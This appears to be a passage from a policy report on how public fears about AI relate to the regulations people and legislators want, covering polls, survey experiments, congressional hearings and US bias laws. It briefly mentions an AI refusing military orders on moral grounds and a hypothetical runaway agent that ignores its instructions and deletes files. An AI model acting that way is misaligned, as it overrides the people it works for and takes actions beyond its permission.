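Every proposal here except the temporary ban is very popular, partly because people give up nothing by agreeing. Quinnipiac did mention slower development as a consequence of safety standards, and 86% still agreed. But when Demand Progress asked people to choose between more government oversight with slower progress and less oversight with faster progress, only 54% chose oversight, while 23% chose speed and 23% were unsure. The 76% who wanted proof of safety before release evidently included many people who hesitate when faster progress is offered as an alternative.

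What respondents hear beforehand may also affect their answers. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gives people background on a proposal before asking for their opinion. Its questionnaire, Program for Public Consultation (2025), opens by mentioning AI's new capacities, then the concern that AI programs might cause unintended harm or that people might misuse them, and then the calls for regulation that have followed. This background gives people something definite to judge, which helps when the rules are unfamiliar. However, it also introduces the fear and the idea of regulating together, so the answers can't show whether people would have connected the two themselves.

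Polls that make people choose between rules are more useful here. The AI Policy Institute has given American voters several such choices. They preferred safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%, and a temporary ban to no rules by 63% to 17%. The institute is not neutral. Its *New Polling* (2026) presents the results alongside a call from the AI Policy Network for AI legislation "now", and both results suit that position because some kind of regulation wins each time. This order of preference still looks believable because it agrees with Quinnipiac's results and with a September CBS News poll, which found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

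Quinnipiac's figures imply that adults who fear extinction are more likely to support independent safety standards than to support stopping development. While 73% of adults are concerned about human survival, only 30% would stop development. Even if all of that 30% were among the concerned, they would make up only about two in five of them. At least four in five of the concerned must support independent safety standards, because only 14% of all adults do not.

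In theory, either licensing or a ban could address the risk of extinction, depending on whether a reliable safety test exists. Most worried Americans seem to lean towards checks, perhaps because they assume such a test exists or soon will. But fear hardly sets them apart, because by the same arithmetic, nearly half or more of everyone else supports the standards too.

Fear of job loss fits the theory less well, because the theory treats these losses as something to compensate. Almost three-quarters of Americans told Ipsos they wanted the government to prevent job loss. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026), based on a March 2026 survey of 2,500 adults, found that people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely than others to want AI restricted. Horton (2026), in *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption*,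 reports strong support in the King's College London study for both tighter regulation and government-backed retraining. Retraining is a transfer, as the theory predicts, but many people apparently want to keep the jobs as well as help those who lose them.

In the Rutgers survey, people wanted disclosure, as theory predicts for fear of bias. But around half of Americans also rejected AI in whole areas of decision-making, which theory predicts only as an exception, for uses that people reject on principle. Half is a large share for an exception, and it is more than the 30% who would halt work on powerful AI. Taken at face value, people are readier to forbid AI in a parole hearing than to stop the building of systems that might kill everyone, which is roughly the opposite of what theory predicts about bans. The comparison is loose, because rejecting AI for a decision is weaker than wanting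 a law against it, and because halting all powerful AI would mean giving up far more than keeping it out of parole. How much people would have to give up may better explain where they will accept a ban.

### Do more fearful people want stricter rules?

Comparing people with different levels of fear is a better test than comparing national totals. The main American study of this kind, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), uses a nationally representative survey from 2023. It distinguishes soft regulation, such as slowing AI development, from strong regulation, such as banning advanced AI. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both kinds.

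Fear therefore predicted how much regulation people would accept, but not which type. More fearful people were more supportive of both bans and milder measures, which looks more like a general appetite for restriction than a preference for one type of rule over another. These findings are also correlations, and people who dislike new technology for other reasons may report more risk and more support for bans without either causing the other.

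Bullock and colleagues also found that people who trust the government were more favourable to regulation, while people who trust AI companies or AI itself were less so. This could explain why two equally frightened people want different things, if only one of them thinks officials would regulate well. A larger survey in seven countries, reported by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, casts some doubt on this explanation. It asked whether AI requires regulation, and neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms was significantly related to the answers. The two surveys asked quite different questions, though. People can agree that AI "requires regulation" without much trust in anyone, whereas a ban on advanced AI needs a government able to enforce it.

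The 2024 survey of 18 risks could separate the fears better, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about each one. But they asked only two policy questions, about how fast AI should progress and who should manage the risks. More than half of both voters and experts chose international treaties, intergovernmental bodies and non-profit organisations, while about 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and wanted slower progress. That fits the idea of a general appetite for restriction, but voters and AI researchers differ in many other ways, including their employers, so fear is only one possible reason for the difference. The experts were also a self-selected group, since only 120 of the 8,000 invited accepted.

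Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that voters' fears tend to go together. Voters who thought a catastrophe likely also tended to think a financial meltdown likely, and they linked misuse with geopolitical conflict. Experts treated these risks more independently. Because voters' fears overlap, it is difficult to trace a policy preference to one fear, especially with only 400 voters. The anonymised answers are public, however, so a researcher could check whether voters who worry mostly about bias want a different pace from those who worry mostly about catastrophe.

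Democrats in the United States now fear AI more than Republicans do, so comparing the parties offers another rough test of whether stronger fear changes what people want from government. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. Yet similar shares of both parties call human control and the protection of workers high priorities. Here, too, the amount of fear seems to go with how much people want to slow AI development, and much less with what they want the rules to achieve.

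### The seven-country experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg's December 2025 survey is the most careful measurement of what people want from AI rules. It used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals with randomly varied features so that researchers can measure the effect of each feature. The 14,239 participants included at least 2,000 adults from each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

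The proposals varied in their objective (people's safety or technological innovation), their developers (governments or technology firms) and their scope (national or international). For example, a respondent might choose between a national rule written by governments for safety and an international rule written by technology firms for innovation. Each respondent made nine such choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and also rated every proposal from 1 to 7.

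Safety mattered most. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that aimed at safety rather than innovation, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two features. On average, they also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones.

The gap of 12 points means that people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. This somewhat understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same objective. In the remaining pairs, where people had to give up one objective for another, they must have chosen safety about 60% of the time and innovation about 40%. That is a clear majority for safety, but well below the 86% who supported safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll.

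Before their experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to place AI on a scale from always an opportunity to always a risk to human society. Those who saw more risk had a stronger preference for safety, as did those who found AI's consequences unpredictable and those who expected it to affect them personally. Whether people leaned left or right did not shape their choices. People's occupations also did not predict whether they thought AI requires regulation, which is a little surprising if fear for one's own job drives the demand for rules. Lundgren and Tallberg think this suggests that the worry about jobs is broadly shared.

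The experiment is good evidence that frightened people want safer AI, but it provides little evidence about which regulatory instrument they prefer. The scale measures how risky AI seems in general, so a person who fears biased courts and a person who fears extinction can both pick 6. The proposals also don't specify an instrument, so a law aimed at "people's safety" could use a ban, a licence, an audit or the threat of lawsuits. Participants did not have to choose among them.

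The three areas of use are a partial substitute. Before each set of choices, respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI in that area. In Lundgren and Tallberg's account, AI at work raises concerns about job displacement, AI in policing about surveillance and bias, and AI in warfare about the loss of human control. These concerns correspond fairly well to three of the four fears. The same people answered about all three areas, and their preference for safety was almost the same in each.

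Views on who should make the rules varied with where AI was used. People preferred governments to firms for policing and warfare but had no clear preference between them for the workplace, and they favoured international rules more strongly for warfare. So the subject of a rule can affect the kind of rule people want. These differences may come from the settings themselves rather than from fear, since businesses run most workplaces, governments run police forces and armies, and wars cross borders. Lundgren and Tallberg favour this kind of explanation.

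Preferences differed more between countries than between areas. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, modest in India and not statistically significant in China. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. Similarly, in a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, 51% favoured coordinating with other countries and 49% preferred to act alone (Fox News, 2026). Responses split by party, with six in ten Democrats favouring coordination and six in ten Republicans opposing it.

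Bartosz Wilczek and co-authors had earlier studied whether people in ten European countries who see more risk in AI prefer government regulation or industry self-regulation. That choice, too, concerns who writes the rules and doesn't specify which regulatory instrument they would use.

### Experiments that change the fear

A survey can show that fearful people want stricter rules without showing that fear is the cause. To better test whether fear is the cause, researchers frighten a random half of their respondents and compare the two halves' support for strict rules.

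In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

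People can take on a new fear about AI without worrying less about the others, so a campaign about extinction may leave public demand for rules on bias intact. If worry were a fixed quantity, the campaign would reduce that demand, and one kind of law might replace another. Even if demand holds, the campaign could still divert legislators, who have limited time.

Studies have found mixed evidence on whether fear of automation changes which policies people support. In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang told American workers about the existing and likely effects of automation in three survey experiments. The information convinced them that automation threatens American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. The experiments increased fear of job loss without increasing support for transfers, the policy that matches that fear.

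Tobias Heinrich and Christopher Witko got a different result in 2024. As Bullock and colleagues summarise it, presenting AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulating AI, but only among people who knew more about technology. The two findings are compatible, because people who come to fear for jobs may want limits on AI without wanting a larger welfare state, perhaps because opinions about welfare are old and firmly tied to party, while opinions about AI rules are still forming. That would also explain why the polls show so much support for preventing job losses. But two studies with different designs, several years apart, are weak evidence for a general rule.

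None of these experiments varied the kind of fear and also asked people to choose between instruments. Hoes and Gilardi varied the fear and reported its effect on worry. Lundgren and Tallberg varied other features of the proposals, but not the instrument. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between instruments, but didn't first present different voters with different fears.

A researcher could combine these designs by randomly assigning each respondent one story, about a biased lender, a wave of layoffs, an agent that ignores its instructions or a threat to human survival, and then offering everyone the same choice of ban, licence, disclosure rule, audit, liability or transfer. The hard part would be separating the type of harm from its severity. Extinction is far worse than an unfair loan decision, so if the extinction story produced more support for bans, severity alone might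 explain the difference. The stories would therefore need to vary the scale of the damage separately. For example, a biased system could wrong a single applicant or ruin millions of lives, and a runaway agent could delete one company's files or shut down a country's power grid.

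## Which fears do legislators voice, and what do they ask for?

Hearings, committee reports and debates often link fears about AI to regulatory instruments no more clearly than polls do. This is surprising because legislators, unlike poll respondents, eventually have to name an instrument if they want to act on a fear. Many legislators describe a harm without naming one, and the people who do name one tend to be witnesses who came to the hearing with it in mind.

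### The Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings

A subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings called "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT had made AI a public issue. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) sorted short passages from the 15 hours of testimony into themes. She describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Of the 21 she lists, eight worked for technology companies, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and another five had worked in the industry or combined industry work with research. Most of the rest were academics or came from the news business, and no trade union or civil rights group testified.

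Leach found three dominant themes: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must build it in line with American values. Only the last involves much fear, mostly of China. Senators also repeated witnesses' hopes but left out their qualifications. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company's systems could not yet help cure cancer, but the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

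The belief in inevitability affected the choice of instrument. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but despite his fears he dismissed a pause in development as unachievable. "I don't think it's going to happen", he said, and he compared the industry to a gold rush. IBM's Christina Montgomery offered a narrower remedy, "precision regulation", which would regulate particular uses of AI but not the technology itself.

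Leach did not count how often each theme came up. She was looking for shared beliefs that rest on older ideas of progress or suit the industry, so finding them doesn't show that senators talked less about harm. Two of the six hearings dealt with AI's effects on journalism and with election deepfakes. Her account of the remedies also leaves out licensing. At the first hearing, Altman asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed a licensing scheme. Worry about very powerful AI therefore led to proposals for licensing, as theory predicts, although Altman ran a company that would need a licence.

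In *Looking through a policy window*, an analysis of the wider federal agenda, Daniel Schiff found that advocates of AI ethics had been remarkably successful at getting social and ethical questions discussed. But policymakers added those questions to a traditional innovation policy aimed at economic growth and advantage over rivals, rather than replacing that policy.

### What state committees wrote down

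State committees on AI usually publish their concerns and recommendations. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found 31 states with such committees and analysed the 18 that had issued reports, nearly all between 2023 and 2025.

The researchers scored how each of 18 reports covered AI's benefits in nine sectors, such as health and education. A report got 0 for a sector if it mentioned no benefits, 1 if it mentioned them in passing and 2 if it discussed them in substance. They scored risks the same way, so a sector could get up to 36 points for each. Government services got 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health got 23 and 17. No committee mentioned any risk for agriculture.

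Migineishvili and colleagues then applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test takes the difference between the benefit and risk scores for each sector in each state, ranks these differences by size, and checks whether they lean toward benefits or risks. The result (a statistic of 330.0, p < 0.0001) means that a pattern this lopsided would be very unlikely if committees had treated benefits and risks alike. Scores from the same state may resemble one another, which can make the result look more certain than it is, so the researchers ran further checks.

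A bigger problem is that scoring by sector would miss some of what committees wrote about risk, because they tended to discuss risks in general terms and benefits sector by sector. Many committees also had instructions to look for benefits, since 11 of the 18 gave economic growth as a reason for their work. The gap is probably real, but it is weaker evidence of complacency than the p-value suggests.

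The risks that committees mentioned match only two of the four fears well. Discrimination appeared in 61% of the reports, and inequality or worsening jobs in 44%. About one report in six mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, a risk that 48% of the academic papers in the comparison discussed.

Committees recommended risk assessments, transparency, human oversight and a good deal of public education about AI. Many argued that transparency would help reduce bias, and Texas's committee proposed mandatory assessments for high-risk uses. These requests are roughly what theory predicts for fears about bias. But committees often listed remedies separately from risks, so it is hard to tell which risk a given remedy was meant to address. Vermont's committee discussed AI's dangers but recommended no new state regulation. Hardly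 any committee considered slowing or refusing the use of AI, an omission that Kaminski's account of risk regulation would lead us to expect.

Industry was well placed to influence these recommendations. New Jersey's committee stressed inclusiveness, but 19 of its 35 outside contributors came from industry and three from civic groups.

### Two House sessions in 2026

On April 16, 2026, two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee held an informal roundtable on AI and American power. Anthropic had recently limited access to its Mythos model because it could break into computer systems, and several members were clearly worried. The table lists concerns reported in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story on Rep. Dave Min's website.

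| Member | Concern | Instrument named |
|---|---|---|
| James Walkinshaw (Democrat) | Federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots | None |
| William Timmons (Republican) | Pornography that uses a real person's likeness | Asked whether it should be illegal |
| John McGuire (Republican) | AI refusing lethal military action on moral grounds | None |
| Yassamin Ansari (Democrat) | AI in the war with Iran, energy use and the climate | None |
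| Dave Min (Democrat) | A "revolution" if Congress fails to prepare for AI's effects | None |
| Maxwell Frost (Democrat) | Technology outpacing Congress, with disastrous results | "Guardrails", unspecified |
| Eli Crane (Republican) | "Engineering our own destruction" | None |

Only Timmons came close to naming a specific measure, a ban on one use of AI. The harm he raised was also the easiest to define in a statute. Crane raised the largest fear, and Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told him "I don't think it's going to kill us". Atkinson still wanted the government to fund safety research. In his prepared remarks, *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power*, Atkinson (2026) treated the fear of job loss as a problem in itself, because it makes Americans resist a technology he thinks they need to compete with China.

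The session's purpose may explain some of the empty cells. The chairman, Eric Burlison, opened it with a speech against "red tape" (House Oversight Committee, *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity*, 2026), and members had no bill in front of them. A short news story may also omit proposals that they made. Still, seven members of Congress voiced a fear about AI, and most apparently did not say what the law should do about it.

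A February 3 House hearing on AI at work was much more specific. Members debated whether to require transparency and bias checks or let companies police themselves under existing statutes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers Weigh Government's Role in Lowering AI Risk to Workers* (2026). Two former federal labour agency officials testified on opposite sides.

In *Testimony of Tanya L. Goldman*, Goldman (2026) warned, for example, that a hiring model may predict success for applicants named "Jared" or those who played lacrosse at school, and that an automated management system may penalise a pregnant worker for breaks her employer has already agreed to. She asked Congress to make employers disclose their use of AI, put a human in charge of important decisions, and assess systems for bias before and during use. She also wanted workers to be able to sue and suggested that some uses might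 deserve a ban. She named several bills, including the No Robot Bosses Act, which was then in committee.

In *Written Testimony*, Bradford Kelley (2026), a lawyer at Littler who advises employers, called worries about discrimination, surveillance and job displacement legitimate but argued that they "do not justify a rush to enact AI-specific workplace regulations". He wanted officials to explain how existing laws apply to AI. For example, an interview program that marks down candidates for poor eye contact may already break disability law. He pointed to new rules in Colorado and New York City as examples of what happens when legislators hurry.

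Kelley and Goldman both fear bias but want different instruments, and they disagree about whether existing law works. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, had an initiative on AI that went quiet. Kelley took the silence as a sign that the agency had found no gap in the law. Goldman said that the Trump administration had withdrawn guidance and that the agency had dismissed every complaint based on disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be illegal because of its unequal results, even unintended ones. That doctrine is critical for biased software because the bias is seldom intended. If Goldman is right about enforcement, existing law protects applicants less than Kelley implies. Shavell's point about harms that victims cannot see also supports Goldman's position.

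Members themselves were less definite. Lokmat Times' *US Congress presses for stricter AI workplace rules* (2026) reported that the senior Democrat, Mark DeSaulnier, described employers tracking bathroom breaks and screen activity, but that the two parties broadly agreed only on the need for better data. Democrats also raised job displacement. The remedies closest to that fear in *House Holds Hearing on AI in the Workplace* (2026), a summary from a career-education association, are an economist's request for better statistics and a bipartisan bill to expand virtual-reality job training, the only one of the two that resembles a transfer.

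### Outside the United States

British parliamentarians have also favoured different responses to the same harm. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that voluntary testing by the government's AI Security Institute had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. She noted that even Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, wanted mandatory vetting of models before release. Such vetting would resemble licensing. The minister pointed instead to rules at the point of use and to new powers over illegal content from chatbots, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Dodds may have concluded from the images that voluntary tests had failed, or she may already have favoured vetting and cited them because they are real and easy to understand.

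Legislators' fear for children has been more closely matched to a remedy. A February 2026 motion signed by 39 MPs expressed concern that companion-style chatbots need not tell users clearly and repeatedly that they are not human, and that children may take them for real people (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence chatbots* (2026)). The complaint itself implies the remedy, a rule requiring disclosure.

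Legislators have discussed the larger fears in a more open-ended way. MPs debated AI safety in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, where debates cannot end in a vote on the topic (Parallel Parliament, 2025), so nobody had to commit to a remedy. A month later the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones raised a cyber-espionage campaign that used AI agents, and mentioned that he had signed the AI Red Lines initiative, which seeks international agreement on things that AI must never do (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). In his case, a fear related to loss of control came with support for something like a ban.

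Researchers have also begun to compare whole parliaments. Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied how speakers framed AI from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) extends the method to speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments. Its statistical model compares party families while allowing for differences between countries and years, which is a good way to separate the effects of party and country. Linking frames to policy instruments still takes a further step, because a speaker who presents AI as a threat to jobs may request retraining, a ban or nothing.

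### Asking officials directly

Politicians choose what to bring up in speeches, a weakness that surveys avoid. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. For the years 2025 to 2050, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. On jobs in their own community, 48% expected a decrease and 17% an increase. About a fifth didn't know what AI would do to bias and discrimination.

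Some of their preferred policies fit these fears. Stricter data privacy rules, which clearly address surveillance, had the most support at 80%. Retraining had 76%, rules to make AI safe, robust and fair had 72%, and audits of hiring systems for bias had 52%. But only 24% supported a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and 58% opposed it. Older opinions about work and welfare probably explain why officials accept retraining but reject a basic income. Fear of job loss can't explain the difference, because both policies are transfers.

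Comparing the parties tests more directly whether fear shapes support for regulation. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on most of AI's risks and benefits, yet Democrats were consistently more favourable to regulatory policies, including hiring audits and a stronger safety net. These are averages, so they don't prove that a Democrat and a Republican with identical fears would disagree, but they suggest that fear influences support less than party does.

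Just over half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which gives the people who brief them some power. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* describes a late 2021 experiment on which kinds of briefing engage legislators. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some only described the organisation. Their 2024 summary for LSE, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, reports that stories engaged the offices as much as expert information did. Emails about ethical harm also engaged them as much as emails about economic competitiveness, whichever party the legislator belonged to.

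Opening an email does not show support for a bill, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release. Still, it suggests that Republican offices were paying some attention to ethical harms at that time. If they later opposed rules on bias, a lack of interest in the subject is not the most likely reason.

Public concern may influence when federal policymakers discuss AI more than which harms they discuss, roughly as Kingdon's theory would predict. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared economic, geopolitical and ethical framings of AI, using statistical models of change over time to test whether the public's messages came before the policymakers'. The public led policymakers' attention to AI in general but had no special influence on their attention to ethics. Public discussion mattered only when it concerned AI's economic side.

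### Stated fears and earlier aims

A legislator or witness who already wants a rule has an incentive to attach it to whatever people currently fear. One way to check for this is to ask whether the proposal would still make sense if AI caused no harm. In her testimony, Goldman asked for bias assessments for automated hiring, which would be unnecessary in that case. But she also asked for the Protecting the Right to Organize Act, a general bill to strengthen unions, which its supporters would want regardless of AI. Coding all her requests as responses to fear of AI would overstate how much that fear explains.

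Some speakers also offer much the same remedy for different harms. Kelley said existing law covers discrimination, surveillance, unpaid hours and harassment. Goldman proposed disclosure, human review and assessments for a wide range of problems. Both may be right, but someone who prescribes one remedy for every harm is probably not choosing it because of a particular fear.

The speed with which local officials changed their views is the best evidence that fear influences their positions rather than just justifying ones they already held. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, narrowing the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. Fixed views about government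 cannot explain a 25-point rise among Republicans in a year. However, Hatz and colleagues could not rule out other causes, and the question was about regulation in general, so the results don't show whether officials who came to support it wanted licensing, labelling or something else.

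## What rules has fear of bias produced?

Over about ten years, American legislators have responded to the fear of biased software mostly by requiring companies to tell people that software is being used to judge them. Laws requiring audits are much rarer, although in theory audits suit this fear as well as notices do, and the most ambitious law requiring anything like an audit never took effect. The main exception is police face recognition, which San Francisco and more than a dozen other cities banned.

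### Two findings that made bias a public issue

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Julia Angwin and her colleagues obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk.

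The program's maker, Northpointe, replied that a score meant much the same for everyone, because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both claims can be true. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 300 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, a program flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of those it flags reoffend. In the first group, it flags 500 people, 300 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who don't reoffend, or 40%. In the second, it flags 300 people, 180 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who don't reoffend, or 17%.

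Researchers soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can treat them equally on all of these measures. A law that requires an unbiased program therefore has to specify a measure, and the program may still look biased on another.

Early rules avoided that choice by requiring disclosure. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS, but required a written warning about its limits, including questions about how it rates minority offenders. Idaho's legislature considered banning the use of such tools before trial until they were shown to be free of bias, but the law it passed in 2019 instead opened their data and workings to public inspection.

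The other finding came from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, and about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying a suspect, so the study was only indirect evidence about police software. In December 2019, after San Francisco had passed its ban, a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested identification itself and found that many programs produced far more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

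### New York City's audit

New York City's Local Law 144 is the clearest example of the audit that theory recommends. The city passed it in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and they must publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

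The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool advances 150 of 300 men and 60 of 200 women, the selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

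Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires an audit and disclosure of the results but sets no such threshold, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 can publish it and keep using the tool. The ratio doesn't show whether the rejected women were as well qualified as the men, and the audit doesn't cover age or disability.

Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because some may not use a covered tool, and employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool influences decisions enough to be covered. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has no covered tool or is hiding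 one, and the paper's title refers to this uncertainty.

The State Comptroller, New York State's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement of the law and in December 2025 called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary on 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Those violations matter most, because an applicant who receives no notice doesn't know there is anything to complain about. A disclosure rule that relies on complaints therefore has the same problem that Shavell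 identified with lawsuits. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### Colorado's law, before and after

Colorado came closer than New York to the full combination of audits and notices. Its AI Act of 2024 covered decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, education, legal services and essential government services. Developers of "high-risk" systems and the "deployers" who use them had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination". The signed text, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), defined this as the use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability.

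A duty of care is vague, so the Act listed steps a company could take to be presumed to have met it. *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) required a deployer to have a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment and review each system yearly. The deployer also had to notify people about the system, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal. Each impact assessment had to analyse the risk of discrimination and describe what the company had done about it. Unlike a New York employer, a Colorado company could write the assessment itself, and the Act did not prescribe a statistic.

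Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 and objected to it the same day. He wrote that discrimination law usually prohibits discriminatory conduct, whereas this Act regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent" (DLA Piper, 2024). He also disliked its "complex compliance regime". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had urged him to veto the bill, partly because nobody had first analysed where existing law fell short.

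But industry was divided. Workday, which sells hiring software, congratulated Polis on the Act. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the bill "basically has its origins in model legislation written by an HR tech company". Colorado's bill also drew on a Connecticut bill that failed that year; Connecticut passed a different AI act two years later. Fear of bias may explain why Colorado wanted a law, but the requirement for impact assessments came at least partly from existing drafts, much as Kingdon would expect.

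The Act never took effect. In 2025 legislators failed to pass three bills to amend it and postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. Polis then appointed a working group that included business, technology and labour leaders, and its proposal became Senate Bill 189. The bill passed the House by 57 to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on May 14, 2026. It repealed the 2024 Act and replaced it with a narrower law, which the Colorado General Assembly summarises in *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

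| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after substantial changes | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Notice that software is involved | Before the decision | Before the decision; a prominent public notice is enough |
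| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data, and an appeal to a human if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem (until 2030) |

The new law keeps the notice requirements but drops the required assessments. Suppose a bank's software rejects a woman's loan application. She learns that software played a part and can ask a person to review the decision. But nobody has to check whether the software rejects women more often than similar men, and a reviewer who sees only her file may find nothing wrong.

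### Which objections won

The objection to compliance costs clearly prevailed. Polis and the technology industry had raised it from the start, and the 2026 Act removed the duties they found most burdensome. Representative Jennifer Bacon, a sponsor, told a House committee that developers should have to explain their systems to the companies using them more than to the attorney general, according to TSS Colorado's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*. Polis's objection about intent also succeeded in practice, since the new law has no separate duty to prevent unintended discrimination.

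On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 Act, and the federal government joined the case two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting some efforts to increase diversity. In its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the government also argued that companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems until the differences disappeared, and so would make decisions with race in mind.

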